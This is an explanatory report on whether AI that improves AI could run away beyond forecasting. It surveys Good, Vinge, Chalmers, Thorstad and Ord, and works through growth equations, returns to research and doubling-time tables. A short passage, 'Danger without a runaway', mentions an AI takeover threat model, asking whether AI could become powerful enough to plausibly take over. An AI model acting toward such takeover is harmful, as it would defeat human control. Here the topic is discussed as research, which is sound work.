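# Could AI that improves AI run away beyond forecasting, and what would have to happen first?

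## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. In the version that most writers discuss today, artificial intelligence brings it about: AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the improved systems do that work better, and each round of improvement arrives sooner than the last. The statistician I. J. Good named this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later made "singularity" the familiar word for what it would lead to. Some companies now pursue the process on purpose. Richard Socher, who launched a firm called Recursive Superintelligence in May 2026, wants "the entire process of ideation, implementation, and validation of research ideas" to run automatically,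 as TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) reported. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, AGI for artificial general intelligence.)

The claim usually combines three assertions: a singularity requires AI that improves AI faster than humans can, the course of events can't be forecast once AI does so, and AI has to take many smaller steps of improvement first. TechCrunch's article presents the first assertion in its popular form, in which the loop can close once AI systems manage the upgrade cycle "better than humans", with computing power as the only remaining limit. One assertion can be true without the others. AI might outpace human researchers and still make smaller and smaller gains, a runaway might follow a curve that observers can calculate, and a long series of intermediate steps might take decades or a few months.

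### Good's machine and Vinge's wall

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that the machine could design better machines than humans can, and that "there would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that human survival depends on building one early, and that someone would more likely than not do so within the twentieth century. The argument for an explosion takes up only a few sentences, which Vinge (1993) quoted at length in *The Coming Technological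 Singularity*. Much of Good's paper is a theory of how brains work, because he thought the machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". They imply that a better machine would be built, but an explosion requires that step to repeat without its gains shrinking away. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies this repetition. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find.

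Good also set a very high standard, a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task. Later writers lowered it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from Good onwards. One of them, published by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, requires only AI that could stand in for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. Such a system might start the loop even if it were useless at law or poetry.

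Vinge came to the subject from fiction. By his own account in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote about the singularity in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Ten years later, he presented the essay that popularized the term at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought writers who tried to tell specific stories about future technology had already "felt an opaque wall across the future". He could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind among the animals, for what would happen a month or two after the event.

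Vinge traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann. Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of ever faster technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw the superhuman mind as the essence of the singularity.

Some parts of the claim appear more clearly in these texts than others. The condition that AI improves AI comes from Good. Vinge did not strictly need it, because only some of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involve an AI that designs its successor. The routes were AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The limit to forecasting comes mainly from Vinge, although Good expressed a version of it when he wrote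 of the machines' own designs, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" On the many steps that come first, Vinge expected symptoms such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, but he thought the event that set off the runaway would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He also allowed that there might be no runaway, and wrote that hardware progress would then level off because people had failed to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

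### Three ideas that share the word

Yudkowsky (2007), an early and influential writer on the risks of advanced AI, divided claims about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger version.

"Accelerating change" is the view that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. In its strong form, technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and one can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. The "event horizon" is Vinge's idea that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting such a mind would require being as clever as it is. The "intelligence explosion", which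 Yudkowsky ascribed to Good and himself, is the idea that minds able to improve minds create a positive feedback loop. In its strong form, the loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while their strong forms tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of chip progress to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who denies that such predictions are possible, and the strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which progress departs from the old curve. So a person can accept one idea without accepting the others. For example, an economist can work out the conditions for a runaway without believing that the future beyond it is unpredictable,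 and someone sceptical of runaways can accept that a mind much cleverer than ours would baffle us.

Economists have added their own meanings. William Nordhaus, for example, defined the singularity in 2021 as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, according to Cunningham's survey. A statistical office could check whether growth had passed that threshold, and the definition does not rule out forecasting what comes afterwards.

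### How AI progress is made

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Developers train it by running data through it on specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Progress therefore depends on chips, algorithms, data and the labour of the people who devise the algorithms, gather the data and test ideas. A feedback loop arises when AI supplies some of that labour. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, human labour and AI capabilities together produce better algorithms, and those algorithms and the chips used for training produce more capable AI.

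Computing power, or "compute", has three uses in this process. Training compute is used to make a model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, for instance by training small models to see whether a new method helps. Inference compute runs existing models, whether they answer customers' questions or work as automated researchers. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among these uses, so running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments.

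Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure this as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of that compute. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training time needed to match its score on predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explained the idea in a video for prospective shareholders that Willison (2026) transcribed. In his example, a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train. A fourfold "compute multiplier" lets the company train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would once have needed 400. Brown called the product of physical chips and such multipliers "effective compute".

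Software improvements of this kind don't require anyone to design or manufacture new chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three loops on this basis, one through software, one through chip technology and one through chip production. The research group expects AI to take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since one trip round it means training a new model. Chip production comes last and is slowest, because it means building new plants. A software-driven intelligence explosion is one that comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, on a fixed stock of chips. A loop's generation time is how long one trip round it takes, and Ord argues that models of the explosion have neglected it.

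Three measures of this process recur in the evidence. Uplift is the factor by which AI help raises the output of researchers or engineers, so an engineer who gets twice as much done with AI has an uplift of 2. The other two measure model capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their estimates and warn that both capability measures have flaws.

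### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period of time. It can be very fast, but its doubling time stays the same, so in this technical sense it does not accelerate. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Ord stresses that there are two kinds of such growth, which common models do not distinguish. The table shows three invented quantities that each start at 2 and reach 4 after one year.

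| Years | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | – |

The exponential quantity doubles every year. The double exponential quantity squares every year, so its doublings come closer and closer together, but it is finite at every date. The hyperbolic quantity takes a year for its first doubling, six months for the next, then three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to two years, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 2. Growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular growth, and of the three, only the hyperbolic quantity has a singularity in the mathematical sense. At a year and a half, the values in the three columns are still 5.7, 7.1 and 8, a spread that a noisy measure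 of AI capability could easily hide.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Something would stop or change the process before the date when the equation reaches infinity, much as an animal population that starts out growing exponentially eventually runs out of room. People who use such models mean that a hyperbola could fit a substantial part of the growth better than an exponential.

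### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Yudkowsky popularised "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, and people now use the term to mean different things. In a short research note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that all the uses share only the idea that models' capabilities feed back into improving models. The note lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

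These senses describe different situations. A laboratory whose programmers work a fifth faster with an AI assistant has feedback, but may have neither autonomy nor acceleration. One that has replaced all its researchers with AI is autonomous, but its progress slows down if every new model brings a smaller gain than the last. Progress could also accelerate while people still do an essential part of the work. Even a single author may need more than one sense. Clark and Favaro published their definition in June 2026, and Cunningham records that in the same month Clark also distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous one, from a "prosaic" version in which AI laboratories see a compounding speedup in their productivity. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that the terms "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally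 different ambitions.

The METR researchers responded by giving up "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Ord keeps it in a deliberately wide sense, which this report also uses. In that sense, it means AI contributing to the making of better AI, however much of the work people still do and even if the gains fade. For the runaway loop, this report uses Cunningham and colleagues' term "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour and physical compute stay fixed. A laboratory that moves faster only because it has bought more chips does not qualify. Whether a software loop can do this depends largely on the returns to research, written *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles. This report uses "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years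 of AI progress into months or less, although Cunningham and colleagues reserve that term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. Ord's examples include AI that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016, AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, and the models that now help write the code for their successors.

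## Is it enough that AI improves AI faster than humans can?

AI has fed back into AI research for about ten years without running away, so a runaway loop must need more than feedback. People often say that AI must also improve AI faster than humans can, but they use that phrase for at least three different conditions, only one of which produces self-sustaining acceleration.

In the simplest case, called outpacing, AI systems working alone would make faster progress than human researchers working alone. Cunningham and colleagues define a similar concept, "R&D automatability", as AI's ability to make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, autonomously and at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ human researchers because new methods spread slowly or regulation requires them.

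Another condition is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called the "crossover", the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than the work of others. Bostrom proposed that the rate of improvement equals optimisation power (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Past the crossover, most of the optimisation power comes from the system and grows with its intelligence. If it grows in direct proportion, the system improves by a steady percentage each year when recalcitrance stays the same, by a shrinking percentage when recalcitrance rises, and by a growing percentage only when recalcitrance falls. Reaching the crossover doesn't determine which of these happens.

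For AI improvement to run away, each gain in AI has to raise the next gain by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the average number of people each patient infects. Above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they weaken. The speed of a laboratory's progress is a poor guide to whether its number is above 1. Progress can be rapid below 1 if something other than AI improving AI drives it, and a laboratory can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

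Human population growth shows that amplification doesn't require one group to outpace another. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the Common Era. The next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, although each added twice as many people as the one before. A 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which Ord cites, found that over the very long run the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population. Forethought describes such acceleration as always just one part of an S-shaped curve.

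### Good's inference, premise by premise

I. J. Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from machines outpacing humans at designing better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", which means that no disaster, resource shortage or decision to stop prevents it.

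Chalmers argued that there will be AI because the brain is a machine that people could in principle emulate, and because blind evolution has already produced intelligence once. He argued that AI+ will soon follow because people will probably build AI by a method they can extend beyond the human level. The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument, with each machine building one that surpasses it by a similar margin until the gains add up to AI++.

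This last step requires that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the power to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called a proportionality thesis. Without it, intelligence can level off even if each machine designs a better one. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds one 5% more intelligent than itself, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine in the series is a better designer than its maker, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than humans.

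Chalmers knew that sceptics would attack the thesis here. He replied that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in design. Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average person's, but he helped to invent the computer. This is a fair point about one moment in an open field, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. It doesn't show whether the hundredth improvement to a machine is harder than the first.

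Even if the thesis holds, it yields only a constant percentage gain per generation. If every generation also takes the same time, that is ordinary exponential growth. For the growth rate to rise, the generations must also get shorter. Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI does the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers and so halves the time until the next doubling, which makes the growth hyperbolic. Chalmers treated this "speed explosion" separately from the intelligence explosion, and his argument is strongest when the two happen together.

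### Is designing machines like playing chess?

In January 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question Good's inference, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The best chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. If designing machines resembles chess, exponential gains in a designer's intelligence bring only linear gains in what it can design. Felten made this precise by supposing that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time *T* then grows like *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly. He found diminishing returns of this kind very plausible, though he didn't claim to know that machine design works this way, and he thought the burden of proof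 was on those who believe in an explosion.

Ord offers the best answer, which is that the line is straight only on some scales. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and nobody has shown that one scale is more natural than the other.

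This weakens Felten's example but doesn't make it evidence for an explosion, because exponential inputs that produce exponential outputs are still only steady growth. The software loop can run on algorithmic efficiency, not on Elo or anything like it, because if an AI researcher needs half the compute, a second one can run on the same chips. Felten himself says that chess algorithms improved exponentially. But we can't tell from the chess record how much extra research each improvement took, and amplification depends on that.

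In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), another philosopher, David Thorstad, made a broader case against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argued that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides enough to support the growth it assumes. His reasons for doubt include that good ideas become harder to find, one bottleneck can stall a process with many parts, physical resources are limited, and exponential growth in computing has tended to bring much slower gains in what computers can do.

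The first of these has the firmest evidence. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The best reply is that, even if that figure is right, an AI workforce could grow faster than the research gets harder. Chip density doubled about twenty times in the four decades they studied, so an 18-fold rise comes to roughly 15% more effort per doubling. Better chips don't add human researchers, but they would enlarge an AI workforce, perhaps doubling it each time chip performance doubled. That would far outweigh a 15% rise in difficulty.

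Research on software may get harder much faster than research on chips did. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies of software and AI algorithms, like those of traditional industries, find no self-sustaining acceleration without additional feedback loops. AI labour would be such a loop, so these studies can't settle the question alone. Thorstad's evidence gives good reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the loop must fade. Even if his conclusion is right, progress could still run away for a time. For example, AI could make five years of progress in a few months and then hit a bottleneck, which would fall well short of the hypothesis he attacks.

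### A jump in speed that fades

An invented example shows how AI can outpace people without starting a runaway. An AI laboratory has been doubling the efficiency of its software every ten months, hiring steadily to keep up that pace as research gets harder. It then hands all the research to AI systems that together work five times as fast as its staff, and it buys no more chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes three times as much work. The factor of three is made up, but there are reasons to expect research to get harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that researchers can find each idea only once, and that they have already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data.

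| Doubling | Time the old staff would need | Speed of the AI researchers against the old staff | Time the AI researchers take | Time they would take if each doubling needed only 1.5 times as much work as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 5 times | 2 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 30 months | 10 times | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 90 months | 20 times | 4.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 4 | 270 months | 40 times | 6.8 months | 0.8 months |
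| 5 | 810 months | 80 times | 10.1 months | 0.6 months |

In the first year after the switch, the laboratory makes nearly three years of progress at its old pace. In the second year, it makes little more than one. By the fifth doubling, each doubling again takes about ten months, as it did before the switch. Progress slows even though the AI researchers' advantage over the people they replaced grows from fivefold to eightyfold.

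The last column starts with the same fivefold jump, but difficulty rises more slowly. The AI workforce now grows faster than difficulty does, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The returns to research, *r*, are about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

A laboratory would probably hand over its research to AI gradually, over months or years, and the growth rate would climb throughout that time. To outsiders, this could look like the start of a runaway. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up in this way until the generation time can shrink no further, then continue for a while as a faster exponential before levelling off. The speeding up would come from replacing human labour, which can happen only once.

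Laboratories would also keep buying chips. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates what full automation would do if the loop were too weak to run away but compute kept growing exponentially, and credits the underlying point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Automation speeds up progress in two ways. The research workforce grows with the supply of compute instead of with hiring, and better software produces better researchers, who improve the software further. If each gain leads to another half its size, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. In general, the total is 1/(1 − *r*<sub>cog</sub>) times the original gain, where *r*<sub>cog</sub> is the size of each gain relative to the one before it. Using quick guesses for the inputs, Davidson gets software progress 3.3 times as fast as today's. Total AI progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, because he assumes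 that software accounts for half of it. These results depend heavily on the guesses, but the formula shows that a loop just below the threshold can have a large effect. If each gain were 0.9 times the size of the one before it, the total would be ten times the original gain.

A runaway, by contrast, might begin modestly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models the loop under full automation and finds that progress becomes ten times as fast as today's only after about 8.5 doublings of AI technology, a roughly 360-fold improvement. If the speedup were spread evenly, each doubling would make progress about 30% faster. A laboratory whose speed had just jumped fivefold could stay ahead of a laboratory on this path for several doublings, even if its own loop was fading.

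We can't tell whether the loop is running away from how many years of progress fit into one year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a chance of about 60% that automation would compress three or more years of AI progress into a single year, and about 20% for ten or more. Its simulations hold compute constant, so software must also make up for the missing growth in compute, and three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. A laboratory that made software progress at a constant six times the recent pace would therefore reach the three-year mark without accelerating during that year.

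### Acceleration with people still in the loop

Tadepalli offers a model in which AI doesn't need to outpace human researchers for progress to accelerate. In the model, AI research consists of many complementary tasks, so doing more of one can't make up for not doing another. AI performs some of the tasks and people perform the rest. The human share shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. AI working alone would therefore never produce any research, and human researchers working alone would always outpace it.

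AI can improve in two ways. Gains in capability let it perform tasks that only people could do before, and gains in efficiency let the same chips do more work on the tasks it already performs. Each kind of gain has its own returns to research, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to run away. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If capability improves alone, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks and does less on each. When both improve fast enough, the supply of AI labour grows while the human staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. At the degree of complementarity that Tadepalli assumes, halving the human share of the tasks multiplies the most that a fixed staff could achieve with unlimited AI help by about six.

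The crossover is hard to define in such a model. If AI performed 99% of the tasks, most people would say it was doing most of the work. But progress would only slow without the AI and would stop without the people, so by that test the people would be responsible for all of it.

Much depends on the assumption that the human share of tasks keeps shrinking at a steady rate as the technology advances, which Tadepalli calls particularly important. If people always had to do a tenth of the tasks, the same formula would cap research at about 370 times what they could produce unaided. Research could accelerate a long way first, but the acceleration would have to end as research approached that cap. Even with steady shrinkage, Tadepalli doesn't treat acceleration as assured, and finds it in 49% of simulations.

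### Danger without a runaway

A runaway is not the only outcome that matters. Greenblatt and Mallen find it useful to focus on a result rather than a growth curve. They ask whether a leading developer could build AI powerful enough to plausibly take over without first using AI to raise compute production more than tenfold. A large one-off speed-up might be enough for that, depending on how far present systems are from such power.

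Felten was calmer about exponential growth. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in total, and in his judgement this did not fundamentally change human existence, because people still had to find ways to turn computing into things they care about. But they had decades to do so. Ord imagines that AI makes AI research permanently ten times faster but leaves the shape of the curve of progress unchanged. There would be no runaway, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord thinks this would introduce many of the same dangers as a runaway. Safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond might not speed up to match. New models could arrive with larger jumps in ability, leaving less chance to learn from the harm done by weaker ones. A lead of a few months over a rival could come to represent several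 years' worth of progress.

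## When would the loop keep speeding itself up?

AI research speeds itself up if each improvement raises research effort by a larger factor than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. The economist Charles Jones published an equation for these two effects in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Several recent models of AI improving AI start from the same equation.

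### From Jones's equation to a threshold

In Jones's equation, the speed of progress depends on the amount of research labour and on how advanced the technology already is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. For AI software, *A* can stand for algorithmic efficiency. The long-run outcome depends on the exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta).

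Economists call the effect behind λ "stepping on toes". Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. There would be no such loss at λ = 1, while at λ = 0.5 doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 1.4.

β reflects "fishing out", in which researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. If β were 0, a fixed staff could improve the technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.5, that percentage falls by about 29% each time the technology doubles. With any β above 0, a fixed staff can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones explained steady growth by arguing that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, which supplied the extra researchers.

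As Ord explains, AI can supply them much more directly. Suppose that AI does all the research and that a laboratory sets aside a fixed amount of compute, *C*, to run it. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of labour is *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>

The exponent on *A* is now the growth exponent, *p* = 1 + λ − β. When efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>. Research also gets harder, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. The next doubling therefore takes less time if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger. This means the loop accelerates when *p* is above 1, fades when *p* is below 1, and produces ordinary exponential growth when *p* is exactly 1.

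Compute appears in the equation only as a multiplier. Twice as many chips would shorten every doubling time by the same factor, but wouldn't change *p*.

Cunningham and colleagues state the same condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Their counterpart to *p* is the sum of two effects. The first is how much existing algorithms directly help or hinder the search for new ones, which is the 1 − β in Jones's equation. The second is indirect, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds new algorithms faster. The indirect effect is the product of these two links, so a weak link can offset a strong one. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.7% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 +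 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.96, so the loop fades. If either link were a tenth stronger, the total would be just above 1.

### Two numbers that share a threshold

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the returns to research, *r*, to describe the loop. In Jones's notation, *r* equals λ/β. If research labour grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at λ/β times that rate, because only then does the extra labour exactly offset the extra difficulty. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, *r* is 2, so software doubles twice for each doubling of research labour.

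λ/β is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is above 1, so *r* and *p* always give the same answer about whether the loop accelerates. They are still different numbers, and the notation in the literature invites confusion, because Ord writes *r* for the exponent that this report calls *p*. The difference can be large. Eth and Davidson consider a loop with *r* = 3 whose first doubling takes a month, and calculate that the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. Someone who mistook the 3 for the growth exponent would expect the second doubling to take only about a week.

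The value of *r* alone doesn't determine how quickly the loop accelerates. Two loops could both have an *r* of 2, one with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the other with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Their growth exponents are 1.5 and 1.1. If the first doubling takes six months in both, the equation reaches infinity after about 20 months in the first loop and about 90 months in the second. At the same *r*, more stepping on toes (a lower λ) brings growth closer to an exponential, whether the loop is accelerating or fading.

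Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate one another's work less than people do. A laboratory can copy an AI system with everything it has learned, and the copies can share databases in a way that people can't share memories. In an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) argued that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would be far more than *n* times as productive, because its parts would communicate much better than separate scientists do. That would put λ above 1, whereas Jones's model assumes that it is at most 1. Neither argument includes a measurement. Both concern coordination and don't address the other source of duplication, which is that thousands of copies of one system may tend to have the same ideas.

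### What a small difference in *p* does

In Jones's equation with AI labour, each doubling takes 2<sup>1 − *p*</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows three hypothetical loops whose first doubling takes six months.

| | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 6.9 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| 6th doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
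| 11th doubling | 24 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 21st doubling | 96 months | 6 months | 0.4 months |
| First 10 doublings together | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |
| First 20 doublings together | 605 months | 120 months | 43 months |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 46 months |

At *p* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. The doubling times of 6, 5.2, 4.5 months and so on add up to 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, when the equation reaches infinity. At *p* = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The loop never stops, but the eleventh doubling takes two years and the twenty-first takes eight.

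The three loops separate slowly. Their first five doublings, which add up to a 32-fold improvement, take 40, 30 and 23 months respectively. In the earlier example of a fivefold jump in speed, the laboratory was much further from the threshold, with a *p* of about 0.4 in the fading case and 1.4 in the accelerating one.

Just below the threshold, a fading loop can still be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider the case where *r* = 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. AI capacity then doubles about 30 times in the first year, which they roughly estimate is five years' worth of progress at the pace of early 2025. The second year brings about a year and a half's worth.

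These calculations assume that *p* stays the same as software improves by factors of thousands or millions. Eth and Davidson defend a constant *r* mainly by analogy. In industries from aircraft to solar panels, each doubling of cumulative production has cut the cost of an item by a roughly constant percentage, in some cases for decades. But this pattern mostly concerns practice in making things, not research, and Eth and Davidson accept that another relationship might describe AI better. Cunningham and colleagues allow elasticities to change. In their framework, a loop can pass the threshold, accelerate for a time and then fall back below the threshold. They call this a growth spurt. Measurements of *r* so far come from periods when people did nearly all the research.

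### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With any *p* above 1, even 1.001, growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Double exponential growth never does, and Ord shows that the equation economists chose leaves out this middle case because it gives *A* a fixed exponent.

The roboticist Hans Moravec came across the gap more than twenty years earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computers get faster exponentially, as they had for decades. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and both become infinite at a finite date, a singularity. Moravec thought it "surely too optimistic" that every new piece of knowledge would multiply speed, since some discoveries merely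 make others obsolete. Growth became exponential when he assumed that speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, but the singularity returned when he assumed that it rises with the square of knowledge. He couldn't solve the cases in between.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't. If the speed of improvement is proportional to a power of *x*, an exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1 in his units, 1.1 gives one at time 10, and 1.01 gives one at time 100. The singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1, but it still occurs for any exponent above 1. If the speed is instead proportional to *x*(1 + log *x*), growth is only double exponential and there is no singularity. Squaring the factor (1 + log *x*) produces one again.

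Ord gives a general test that separates these cases. Let *f*(*A*) be the speed of improvement when capability stands at *A*. A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*<sub>0</sub> to ∞

If the total is finite, the growth is singular and *t*\* is the date of the singularity. If the total is infinite, capability may grow enormously but stays finite at every date. A singularity also requires *f*(*A*) to stay above zero, because otherwise progress stops.

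The test is easier to follow if we add up the time each doubling takes. With *f*(*A*) = *A*<sup>2</sup> and a start at 1, going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, from 4 to 8 an eighth, and the total is 1. With *f*(*A*) = *A*, every doubling takes equally long, so the total is infinite. With *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the doubling times shrink toward zero, roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but their total is still infinite.

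| Speed of improvement proportional to | Growth over time | Singular? |
|---|---|---|
| √*A* | with the square of time | No |
| *A* | exponential | No |
| *A* log *A* | double exponential | No |
| *A* (log *A*)<sup>2</sup> | faster than any hyperbola, but less concentrated in the final moments | Yes |
| *A*<sup>2</sup> | hyperbolic | Yes |

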